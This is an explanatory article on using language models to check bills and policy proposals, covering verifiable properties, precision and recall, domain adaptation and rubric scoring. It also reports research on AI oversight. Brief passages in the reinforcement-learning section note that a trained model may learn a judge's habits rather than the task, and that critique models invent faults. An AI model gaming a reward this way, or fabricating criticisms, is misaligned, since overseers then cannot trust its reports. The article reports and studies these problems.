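# Language models that check policy proposals for human decision-makers

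## What is an evaluative language model, and what can it verify?

An evaluative language model, or evaluator, is a language model that checks a proposal against stated criteria and reports what it finds to the people who decide. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to the text it is given. The term evaluator also covers a pipeline that combines the model with ordinary software, which may fetch the statutes a bill cites or do its calculations. A proposal is any text submitted for a decision, such as a bill, a draft regulation or an application for public funds.

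An evaluator's output is a list of findings. A finding reports the result of one check, together with the passage it concerns and the evidence for it. The evidence carries most of the value, because a reader who has it can confirm or reject the finding without trusting the model. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) puts this condition into a formula. A critique there consists of a claim and a "witness", meaning whatever a verifier needs in order to evaluate the claim, such as a counterexample or an internal contradiction. Let q be a question, a an answer to it, w the witness, V the verifier and B a budget of effort. The critique is valid when

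Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD,

that is, when the verifier upholds it within the budget. For a legislature the budget is a serious constraint. A finding can be correct and still fail this test if a committee clerk would need a week to confirm it.

Several other systems resemble evaluators but do different work. A drafting assistant writes the text that an evaluator would check. Aides in the US Congress already use chatbots to draft text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot, and notes that such tools occasionally invent bills that do not exist. A forecasting model estimates what would happen if a proposal passed, such as how many households would apply for a grant, and nobody can check that estimate against the facts on the day of the vote. An automated decision system grants or refuses a request, and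 the result takes effect without a person's judgment. An evaluator by definition leaves the decision to a person, although an official who approves every proposal with a clean report has in practice handed the decision to the evaluator.

One model can fill several of these roles. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at OpenAI that writes computer code and another that reviews it, both running on the same underlying model.

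### Why legislatures want help with checking

The US House of Representatives has a nonpartisan office of lawyers, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, that turns members' ideas into statutory text. Its head, Warren Burke, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress (2015 to 2016) and 10,564 in the 118th (2023 to 2024) (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). He reported that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, far more than members introduced, as well as 21,484 amendments. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, it received 5,623 requests for legislation, 72% more than in the same period two years earlier.

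Burke did not attribute the rise to AI, and his data suggest that most of it had other causes. By the 117th Congress, which ended a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the number of bills introduced had reached 9,709, about four-fifths of the way to the later total.

In August 2026, news reports said that AI had added to the office's workload. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico article by Owen Dahlkamp, who interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the office. Congressional staff and outside groups now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT and send them in. One person who had advised the office on the technology told Politico that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it afresh. This is an anonymous adviser's impression, and no published record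 of hours supports it. The staffing figures are firmer, with Stan citing Burke's testimony of March 2026 that the office has 78 attorneys, 58% of whom have less than ten years of service.

The errors tend to be small and technical. Moon (2026), in *AI-Generated Bills Are Reportedly Causing Problems In The Capitol*, mentions wrong citations of statutes and a definition of "state" that leaves out the District of Columbia and tribal nations. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, expected AI to miss the distinctions between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes him and adds that congressional staff had trouble with the same distinctions long before chatbots. In the older practice it describes, the House's chief tax drafter questioned committee staff about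 their policy choices before writing the statutory language, a step that is skipped when staff prompt a chatbot instead.

An evaluator could take over part of the checking, but an off-the-shelf model may do it badly. The Congressional Research Service, which writes research and bill summaries for Congress, spent two years testing six models on summarising about 1,000 bills. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Summarising is harder to specify than a check for a missing clause, and newer models will have overtaken some of the six over the two years. The service still asked for money to move to specialised models, which are one of several ways to fit a system to a single field.

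### The link to research on AI oversight

AI safety researchers have for some years studied a similar arrangement called scalable oversight, in which models write critiques to help people supervise work they cannot fully check. In an early experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They reasoned that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its model, CriticGPT, caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist; people working with it reported fewer of those than the model alone. OpenAI later judged CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment and built the code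 reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the factual claims that a model was least sure of, with access to the evidence it had gathered, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the model alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate between two models raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single model arguing for one answer gave no improvement. None of these experiments used bills, which, unlike code, a reviewer cannot test by running.

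### Properties of a proposal, from most to least verifiable

A property of a proposal is verifiable if competent reviewers with the same sources would judge it alike, using a check they can show to others. To score an evaluator on such a property, testers need a reference standard, meaning human judgments or source documents to compare its findings with. Some properties have an excellent reference standard, while others have none.

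The example here is an invented bill that funds home insulation through 40,000 grants of €1,500 each and appropriates €45 million to pay for them. Its preamble misquotes a report on heating costs. It defines an "eligible home" as one where a "supported household" lives, and a "supported household" as one that lives in an eligible home. No clause makes any body responsible for enforcing the grant conditions. The sponsors predict a 10% fall in energy poverty (households' inability to afford adequate heating) and call the bill fair to tenants.

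| Property, most verifiable first | Reference standard | Item in the insulation bill |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a provision | The full text, which reviewers read against a list of required provisions | No enforcing body |
| Arithmetic | A recalculation from the bill's own figures | €60 million of grants, €45 million of funds |
| Faithfulness to a cited source | The cited passage in the original document | The misquoted report |
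| Internal consistency | A copy of the draft in which lawyers have marked each contradiction | The two circular definitions |
| Consistency with other law | The law in force on a stated date, with lawyers' reading of it | None of the six items |
| Predicted effect | Later outcomes, set against an estimate of what would have happened anyway | The 10% fall in energy poverty |
| Desirability | No shared standard; at most a record of what particular people value | "Fair to tenants" |

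The missing enforcement body comes first because two readers of the bill should agree that it is missing. The evaluator can't quote a passage to show an absence, but it can list every clause that mentions a duty, an inspection or a penalty, so that a reader can see within a minute that none of them names an authority. The bill may not need to name one, since an existing housing act might already make an agency responsible for enforcement.

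Grants of €1,500 for 40,000 homes would cost €60 million, €15 million more than the appropriation. The €45 million appropriated would cover 30,000 grants at the full rate, or 40,000 grants of €1,125 each. Ordinary software should do the multiplication. The model's job is to identify the three figures, perhaps forty pages apart, that belong to the same calculation. It cannot determine from the text which figure is wrong. The sponsors may have meant to offer fewer or smaller grants, or they may expect the remaining money from next year's budget.

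The first step in checking the misquoted report is to confirm that it exists, given the habit that The Philadelphia Inquirer describes. A program can then compare a verbatim quotation with the original letter by letter. Checking a paraphrase takes more judgment. Suppose the bill's preamble claims that insulation cuts heating costs by 30%, and the report gives that figure only for detached houses built before 1960. Most reviewers would call this a misstatement, but they would begin to disagree if the simplification were slightly milder. The check also covers only whether the bill represents the report accurately, so it would miss a mistake in the report itself.

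An official cannot approve the first application under the circular definitions, because each term depends on the other. A reader can see the problem once the two clauses are side by side. Checks on definitions have their own methods. Contradictions in real drafts are often less obvious, because an exception in a third clause may resolve an apparent conflict. Lawyers who prepare a reference standard for this property therefore need to record their reasons as well as their marks.

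*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* sorts critiques into three types, and the insulation bill has an example of each. The funding gap supports a claim of incorrectness, with the sum as the witness. A claim of ill-posedness is that the question itself is underspecified or inconsistent, as with the circular definitions. A claim of obscurity is that a reader cannot verify the answer within the budget because steps or assumptions are missing. This applies to the 10% forecast if the sponsors give no method. The distinction is useful to a decision-maker because incorrectness requires a correction, ill-posedness requires a choice about meaning, and obscurity requires more information from the sponsors.

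Checking whether a bill is consistent with other law requires many more sources, and those sources change. An evaluator that compares the bill with last year's housing code may report a conflict that parliament has since removed. Some parts of the task are mechanical. Moon notes that the House's Comparative Print Suite, software that shows how a bill would alter existing law, returns an error when it cannot place a change. Other parts depend on interpretation. An evaluator can quote other statutes to show that many of them define "state" differently from a bill that leaves out the District of Columbia, but the sponsor may have wanted that difference.

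In Ballou's tax credit example, a bill that creates a deduction can be complete, arithmetically correct and free of contradictions, and still be wrong because the member wanted a credit. No one can check for this error without a written statement of the member's intention. If a chatbot turned a one-line idea directly into statutory text, that statement may not exist, and an evaluator would then have nothing to compare the text with.

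The forecast of a 10% fall in energy poverty has no reference standard on the day of the vote. Outcomes will provide one years later, but only if someone can estimate how energy poverty would have changed without the grants. An evaluator can still check whether the sponsors have stated the forecast clearly. If 20% of households are in energy poverty now, a fall of 10% leaves 18%, while a fall of ten percentage points leaves 10%, and the bill should specify which is intended. The evaluator can also trace the forecast's inputs. A forecast that assumes 40,000 insulated homes is inconsistent with an appropriation that covers 30,000 at the full rate. The evaluator can verify this mismatch by arithmetic, without knowing how insulation affects energy poverty.

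The last question is whether the bill is fair to tenants. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about the bill and still disagree on this, one because landlords would receive the money, the other because tenants would have warmer rooms. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that when officials use language models for policy advice, the output may implicitly rank some political principles above others, and so carry assumptions that the responsible minister rejects. An evaluator that scores the bill 7 out of 10 for fairness would do this. It can safely report narrower facts that bear on the dispute, for example that no clause limits rent increases after the work. This only requires checking whether the bill contains a provision, and it leaves people to weigh the forecasts and values.

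The amount of judgment needed once everyone has the same documents generally increases down the table, but individual cases can differ. A bill may contradict the constitution so openly that no lawyer would dispute it, and reviewers may argue at length over a paraphrase.

### Precision, recall and the faults nobody sees

Precision and recall measure how well an evaluator finds problems. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the evaluator reports. Suppose a longer version of the insulation bill contains ten real problems, and an evaluator reports eight problems, of which six are real. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. The two reported problems that aren't real are false alarms, and the four real problems it missed are false negatives.

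Raising recall usually lowers precision. If the same evaluator produced 20 findings, it might catch eight of the ten faults, which would raise recall to 80% but lower precision to 40% (8 of 20). McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern throughout their work on code. Critiques with more claims were more likely to identify the planted bug, but also more likely to include a quibble or an invented problem. They could adjust the balance between recall and precision with a setting that rewarded longer critiques.

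Where to stop depends on what errors cost. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of showing a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real finding saves an hour of later repair, every finding takes ten minutes to verify, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. At 75% precision, each finding saves an average of 45 − 10 − 5 = 30 minutes, so the list of eight saves four hours. At 40% precision, each saves an average of 24 − 10 − 12 = 2 minutes, so the list of 20 saves 40 minutes, and the shorter list is better. But if a fault takes ten hours to repair once it becomes law, the short list saves 58 hours and the long one saves about 73, so the longer list is better.

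Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision in their code reviewer, reasoning that people bypass a tool that raises many false alarms. But programmers can often fix a missed bug the next day, while a legislature may have to pass another act to fix a missed error. This is a reason to accept more false alarms when checking a bill than when checking a program, at least while staff still have time to read them all.

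Precision also matters because a model asked for criticism tends to supply some. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines five models' reviews of claims with a known flaw. One of the researchers read 100 of these reviews and found that 44 identified the flaw and the other 56 raised different concerns, so every review criticised something. The sample was stratified, so the 44 does not estimate general accuracy, and every claim in it did contain a flaw. Still, an office that sends a sound bill to such a model should probably expect objections.

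A tester can measure precision by checking the reported findings. Recall is harder to measure because the report doesn't include the faults the model missed, so the tester must know the full list of faults beforehand. One solution is to plant faults, as McAleese and colleagues did when they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. These known bugs served as the reference standard.

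Scoring against planted faults needs strict matching, or vague complaints will count as finding the fault. *Tampered ML* (2026), which applies the method to the design of machine-learning studies, counts a critique only if it identifies the same element, the same change to that element and the same reason why the change is a flaw. The scorer may not combine separate comments to make a match. Applied to the insulation bill, this rule would reject "the budget section is unclear", which identifies the right place but not the problem, and "€45 million is too generous", because the budget is actually too small. It would accept "€45 million cannot pay for 40,000 grants of €1,500, which cost €60 million".

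Recall measured this way applies to faults like the planted ones. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make naturally, and the same would hold for errors a lawyer plants in a bill. The origin of the draft may matter too. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer found known faults more often in code written by people than in code written by the same model the reviewer ran on. Nobody has shown that the same is true of bills, but a legislature that receives drafts from Claude and checks them with Claude would want to measure recall on those drafts separately.

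Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. At 60% recall, a review has a 40% chance of missing a bill's only serious fault.

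## How is an evaluator fitted to one domain?

A general-purpose model is a commercial or open language model that people use as released and steer only by prompting. Domain adaptation is any step that fits the model to one field, such as writing a rubric, adding a store of documents to search, training the model further or coding rules. To adapt an evaluator to housing bills, for example, a team first chooses the properties to check, writes criteria for them with experts and collects labelled examples. It then picks a method, tests it on documents not used in the adaptation, sets a threshold for each criterion and decides what the system should report when a proposal lacks the evidence needed to judge it.

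### Criteria and labelled examples

The easiest properties to start with are those that can be verified and that come up often enough to supply examples. A missing enforcement body, as in the insulation bill, may qualify, but a fault that appears in three bills a decade is too rare, however serious it is. Ordinary code can handle arithmetic and some legal rules.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to develop the evaluation criteria in *LexReward*. The experts first listed from their own knowledge what a good legal answer needs. They then compared answers by several language models with reference answers and noted errors that their list had missed. The resulting criteria cover style, legal elements (parties, facts, statutes and decisions) and the chain of reasoning, with finer criteria under each. Drafting lawyers could do the same for bills by listing the faults they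 look for, then reading old corrective amendments to find faults they had left out.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a system that writes research reports, found that a better rubric often improved agreement with human experts more than a stronger judging model did. Models and experts agreed least on the grade "partially satisfied", and the system's developers gave no credit for it in training. The team behind Policy Atlas, an evidence tool from the British innovation charity Nesta, also moved towards explicit criteria. It tested a language model as a judge and afterwards wrote a fuller framework for classifying and scoring the strength of evidence.

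Labelled examples are passages for which a qualified person has recorded the right answer. Existing records can supply many of them. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a model that reviews scientific papers from about 40,000 criticisms by human reviewers, each matched with the author's reply. For the test set, two annotators judged each of 2,000 candidate examples and a third person settled disagreements, which left 1,000. A legislature's closest equivalent would be lawyers' comments on drafts, together with the changes that followed.

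### A prompted model with retrieval

In the simplest method, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and puts them into the prompt with the criteria and the proposal. The model then writes its findings. The team needs labels only for testing. It can change a criterion by editing a sentence, and when the law changes, it can replace the outdated file.

Retrieval helps a good deal when the answer depends on a particular text. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) gave a small open model 600 tasks about organisational policies. The model chose the correct decision in 33.5% of them when it had no documents and in 49.8% when the software retrieved passages for it.

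The drawback is that results may not be repeatable. A language model may give different answers to the same text on different runs, and a vendor may change or withdraw the version that an office has tested. An applicant could then reasonably complain that the system flagged a proposal in March but not in April.

### Embeddings with a small classifier

The Stockholm Environment Institute chose a more repeatable method for its database of policy evaluations. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) describes how a language model first extracted 81,758 short summaries from 2,164 audits and evaluations. Nine small classifiers then sort the summaries, one for each variable, such as effectiveness or engagement. The audits and evaluations cover policies that governments have already carried out, so the classifiers sort existing judgments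 and do not evaluate proposals. The same method would work on the clauses of a bill, given suitable labels.

An encoder, a small language model that outputs numbers instead of text, turns each summary into an embedding. This is a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A logistic regression then gives each class a probability. If x is the embedding, and class k has weights w_k and a constant b_k, then

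P(class k) = exp(w_k · x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x + b_j).

Effectiveness has five classes, including one called "No Data". The embedding has 768 numbers, so the effectiveness classifier has only 5 × 769 = 3,845 values to learn. Once these values are fixed, the same summary always gets the same result. Dzebo and Kappe give this consistency as a reason for the design, along with the cost and energy use of running a large model repeatedly.

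A generic encoder has a weakness here. It places "achieved 40% of the target" and "achieved 90% of the target" at nearly the same point, because the wording is almost identical, and a classifier cannot easily separate two points that coincide. SEI therefore adapted two encoders by contrastive training, on 8,852 pairs of texts from 1,281 documents. Contrastive training moves the two texts of a positive pair, which belong together, closer to each other and moves the texts of a negative pair apart. In a textbook version, with d for the distance between the two embeddings and m for a chosen margin, the penalty is

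d² for a positive pair, and max(0, m − d)² for a negative pair.

Suppose the two target sentences form a negative pair, 0.1 apart, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training reduces it by adjusting the encoder until the sentences are at least 1 apart. Over thousands of pairs, the encoder learns to arrange texts by the verdict they report as well as by their topic. Ordered categories fit this scheme poorly because "effective" is much closer to "partially effective" than to "ineffective", yet both count as negative pairs.

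Dzebo and Kappe report that adaptation improved results for six variables and worsened them for three: attribution, content coherence, and outcomes and impact. Their explanation is that these three depend on context and definitions, such as what makes a causal claim strong. For example, "employment rose after the programme began" reads as good news, so training on evaluative language may lead the encoder to represent it as more similar to other good news. Yet the sentence is weak evidence that the programme caused the rise. The explanation is plausible, but the brief includes no separate test of it. The brief's results table also doesn't match its text. The table lists adapted encoders for seven variables, including content coherence and outcomes and impact, and unadapted encoders for attribution and agenda-setting. Either version supports comparing the encoders separately for each variable.

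The accuracy figures also conflict. The text gives a mean of 90% and a range of 81.1% to 100%, but the table shows accuracy from 78.6% for effectiveness to 90.1% for outcomes and impact, with a mean of about 85%. The table is safer to rely on because it includes sample sizes and confidence intervals. The preceding extraction step agreed with human coding about 85% of the time. If the two steps' errors were independent, both steps would be correct for roughly 72% of summaries.

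Small changes to the input had large effects. Adding the language model's written justification for each extraction raised accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Removing page citations lowered accuracy on every variable measured, because the encoders' training texts contained them.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples from one field. SEI fine-tuned its encoders. Teams can also fine-tune a model that writes answers, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 128,000, less than 1% as many.

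In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to public policy. They wrote roughly 21,000 questions on 721 Chinese and 603 US policies, at three levels. Recall questions ask for dates, terms and organisations. Understanding questions concern a policy's aims, the people it affects and its institutions. Application questions involve tasks such as working out a local government's share of a cost increase. They trained one LoRA adapter per level on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), plus a router that picks an adapter for each question.

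Training helped recall and application much more than understanding. For the US, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 35.4% on recall questions and from 46.7% to 57.5% on application questions. Accuracy on understanding questions rose by 1.3 points for China and 0.5 for the US. In a separate comparison, the three adapters averaged 48.9%, compared with 46.3% for a single adapter trained on the same data.

The paper's tables give little support for its claim that the trained model outperforms several larger ones. The model was compared with 11 general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 across two countries and three levels, and it scored higher in only two of the 66 comparisons, each time by less than a point. Experts who could consult the policy texts answered 88.4% of understanding questions correctly, roughly twice the trained model's rate. The recall gains are also of limited use to an evaluator,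 which can look up a date in the current statute and should not rely on its memory of last year's.

Bao and colleagues also built an automatic scorer for open-ended answers. Two language models, drawn at random from a pool of four, grade each answer from 0 to 5 against the key points of a reference answer. Their scores correlated with those of human experts at r = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The mean error was 0.42 points, and 94% of scores fell within one point of the expert's. The paper describes the sample only as "a subset of open-ended responses" without giving its size, so readers cannot calculate how precise these figures are. A separate stability test covered ten answers, each scored three times, and some scores changed by half a point between runs. The scorer also had a reference answer, which a new bill lacks, so the correlation does not show how well a model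 would score a bill.

In another of their experiments, relevant to anyone who writes a test with a model's help, GPT-4o scored 82% on questions it had generated and 75% on questions from a mixed pool of models. The rankings of models on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.34.

### Rubric scores as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer, not a correct answer to copy. Most of these projects use a variant called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge scores each against a rubric. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. In one project, sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a useful signal, according to *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable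 Domains* (2026). A rubric with many criteria gives partial credit, which produces more differences in score for the model to learn from.

*MERIT* (2026) trains a domain judge in this way. The judge decides whether a researcher is suitable to review a given paper, a task for which no large set of correct labels exists. A rubric for each paper lists the expertise needed to review it. The judge earns credit for covering that list with evidence from the researcher's publications, but only if its final yes or no fits the evidence. Under the same rule, an evaluator of the insulation bill would earn nothing if it listed every duty and penalty, found no enforcement body among them, and then reported that the bill provided for one.

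In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to review scientific papers. It first learned to imitate the working steps of a model with 397 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded valid actions, complete reviews, overall scores close to the human average, and rubric scores for technical depth and grounding in the paper. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the small model averaged 0.13 before training, 0.19 after imitation and 0.57 after full training. Part of the gain came from reliability, since the share of valid reviews in the required format rose from 29.2% after imitation to 98.7% after full training. The best competing method, which used the large model, scored 0.55. Training therefore made the small model nearly as good as the large one, which reached 0.60 without this training when the researchers gave it their review procedure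 as a prompt.

The rubric affects whether this training works. Ma and colleagues compared a fixed rubric for all papers with rubrics written for each paper and weakness. The fixed rubric gave roughly the same results as no reinforcement learning, while the specific ones raised the overall score for suggested revisions from 62.8 to 73.4. This suggests that training on bills would need a rubric for each bill, even if the office later checks every bill against the same criteria.

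A rising rubric score is weak evidence of improvement because training optimises that score, and a model may learn the judge's habits instead of the task. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* therefore has two other judges, from different model families, grade the answers without seeing the rubric. Specialist judges do not always outperform general ones. Cai and colleagues trained scoring models from their legal rubrics. The model for legal style picked the better text in 81.75% of cases, against 78.5% for a general scoring model, but the model for legal elements did so in 66.3%, against 68.0% for the general model.

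Judging can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge fees for a run of 50 training steps. The rubric score in that run rose for three passes through the data and then fell. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters than with one of 8 billion that wrote out its verdicts and took 10.7 times as long. Paying experts to write and check the rubrics probably costs more than the judging.

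### When training still beats a prompt

The broadest recent comparison is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026). It replaced the original method on 46 published test sets with Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed-choice questions with a probability for each option. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 test sets. It did so on 4 of the 38 test sets where researchers had trained the original method on labels for the task, and on all eight of the others.

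Jev most often fell short because the annotators followed a convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one data set on hate speech, annotators applied "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promote hate groups, even where nobody called for violence. Jev applied the label literally and used it 85 times, compared with 150 times for the annotators. Jev also fell well short on a task that gives each sentence of a legal document one of seven labels, scoring 52 against the trained method's 77.

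Writing the conventions into the prompt added only 2.5 points. Labels helped far more. With 500 labelled examples and a further set for validation, the researchers used a program to search for better questions and fed the answers into a logistic regression. This closed a median of 72% of the gap to the published method. Encoders fine-tuned on the same labels closed 59%, and LoRA on an open model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%.

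Narrower comparisons fit this pattern. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) finds that prompted models equal or beat a fine-tuned one at recognising sentiment, a task that needs little explanation. The fine-tuned model beat most of them on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Prompted models can also do well on labels with such guidelines, however. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), which sorts the titles of congressional bills into more than 21 policy topics, cites earlier work in which prompted models rivalled custom-trained ones. That topic scheme is the most widely used of its kind, so it may have been in the general models' training data, whereas an office's private drafting conventions would not have been.

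| Method | Labels needed for training | Main cost | Same text, same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model with retrieval | None | A fee for each check | Not reliably |
| Embedding with a small classifier | Hundreds per criterion | Labelling, then almost nothing | Yes |
| Fine-tuned language model | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Labelling, computing and hosting | Only if the office fixes the version and settings |
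| Reinforcement learning with a rubric | Few or none, but tested rubrics | Rubrics, computing and judge fees | As for fine-tuning |

Running costs have become a weaker argument for small classifiers. Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of $0.05 per 1,000 items, and at that price one pass over all of SEI's summaries would cost about $4. Repeatability is still a good reason to use small classifiers, and so is keeping confidential drafts on an office's own machines. Teams can also combine a small classifier with a large language model. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small classifier sorted survey answers, and only those it sorted with confidence below 0.5 went to GPT-3.5, which is now outdated. This cost 4.4% as much as using GPT-3.5 for everything.

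A legislature could reasonably start with a strong general-purpose model and retrieval, then label a few hundred examples for any criterion where the model's judgments keep differing from those of the legislature's lawyers. If the lawyers also disagree with each other, they need to rewrite the criterion before anyone trains a model on it.

### Whole-document tests and thresholds

Passages from one document resemble each other, so splitting them between training and test sets can inflate the test score. SEI's documents yielded about 38 summaries each. If an audit of a rural school programme is mostly negative, and 30 of its summaries go into training and eight into the test, a classifier could get the eight right by associating rural schools with failure. Dzebo and Kappe avoided this by keeping every summary from a test document out of training, and Bao and colleagues kept all questions about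 one policy in the same set. Fang and colleagues also separated their papers by year, training on 2025 submissions and testing on 2026 ones. The equivalent for bills would be to hold out a whole later session, which would show whether the evaluator works on new topics and drafting habits.

Strict separation can leave few examples for testing. SEI's test sets have 67 to 102 summaries per variable. For effectiveness, accuracy was 78.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.7% to 86.0%, and halving the interval's width would take about four times as many examples. Cross-validation, which tests on each part of the training data in turn, gave lower accuracy than the test sets for all nine variables, with a mean of about 81%. The main accuracy figures may therefore be slightly too high.

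Most classifiers output a probability, and the team must decide how high it has to be before the evaluator reports a finding. The cost formula from Trębacz and colleagues gives one way to choose. With the earlier figures of 60 minutes saved, 10 spent on checking and 20 lost to a false alarm, reporting a finding with probability p is worthwhile if

60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) > 0,

which means p above 37.5%. If the fault would take ten hours to repair, the threshold falls to about 5%. A missing enforcement body and a misnumbered clause should therefore have different thresholds. The calculation only works if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 40% of the findings with a probability of 40% turn out to be real.

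The rule for setting thresholds can reverse a comparison between systems. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) sorts articles by policy area and measures success with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. On healthcare policy, a language model scored 62.5 with thresholds chosen by one common rule, below the 75.0 of an older type of classifier. With thresholds chosen to maximise F1 on validation data, the language model scored 90.9. There were only 60 healthcare articles, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain. Teams should choose thresholds on validation data and leave the test set alone until the end, so that they don't fit the system to the data used to judge it.

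### When the evidence is missing

An evaluator needs a way to report that it cannot tell, so SEI made "No Data" a class in every classifier. When a classifier chooses a variable's best rating with too little confidence, the system changes the result to "No Data". A summary of fewer than 20 words can never count as strong evidence. Gaps in the data still affect the final scores, and Dzebo and Kappe acknowledge that a low score may reflect an unsuccessful policy, incomplete reporting or both.

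A model that writes critiques similarly needs the option to report nothing, because such models tend to find something to criticise. Ma and colleagues tested their model on 360 pairs of a paper and a weakness that the paper did not have. It correctly returned no criticism for 78.3% of the pairs and invented one for the rest. Its training data contained only real weaknesses, so adding examples with nothing to report would be an obvious next step. For bills, these would be sound clauses that lawyers had read and not criticised.

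Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe a "policy skill", a package that settles such questions for one kind of check before the model runs. It has ten parts: a name, a version, the sources to search, the required evidence, the permitted outputs, the triggers for human review, the fields to record for an audit, the behaviour on failure, a prompt template and the context in which the skill applies. For the enforcement check on the insulation bill, the required evidence could be the list of clauses on duties and penalties, and the permitted outputs "present", "absent" and "cannot tell". A reference to another act would trigger human review, and a missing annex would force "cannot tell". When the rules change, the office issues a new version, and the record of each old finding still shows which version produced it.

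In the 600-task test, the skill design with audit checks chose the correct decision in 53.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for the same model with ordinary retrieval. All of the skill design's citations pointed to passages the software had retrieved. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues put most emphasis on the routing of cases to human reviewers, where F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.854. However, 453 of the 600 cases required review, so a rule that sent every case to a person would score slightly higher, with an F1 of 0.86 (75.5% precision and 100% recall). The test also used short, mostly invented policies and labels from a single expert, and the researchers had studied the same tasks while developing the system.

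Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tried a controller, a set of fixed rules that could overrule the model. It raised overall accuracy to 61.2%. Of the 401 decisions it changed, 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy on conflicts between policies rose from 40.7% to 100%, because the right answer to all 150 tasks was "needs review" and the rules sent every conflict to review. On risk classification, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 47.3%. The researchers conclude that fixed rules suit explicit conditions, such as a prohibition or a missing mandatory document, and that questions of interpretation should go to a person with the evidence attached.

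## What does a rubric score for a policy proposal measure?

A bill's safety score of 58 out of 100 may measure only something narrow, such as how closely the bill's wording resembles a description of safety rules, though a reader will probably take it to mean that the bill protects people moderately well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Harvard Kennedy School, presents a system that gives scores of this narrower kind to policies for governing AI, including bills, executive orders and technical standards. The researchers publish the rubrics, the weights and most of the scores, so a reader can trace a number back to its parts.

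The rubric is meant to measure how relevant a policy is to a goal. Users must decide for themselves whether the policy is good or would work.

### From expert interviews to a score

The team began with ten policy goals, which it calls attributes, and kept five: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Each attribute has a rubric of six or seven variables whose weights add up to 100%, and the five rubrics have 31 variables in all. The safety rubric gives 25% to testing and evaluation, 15% each to incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight, and 10% each to whistleblower protection, third-party audits and physical safety.

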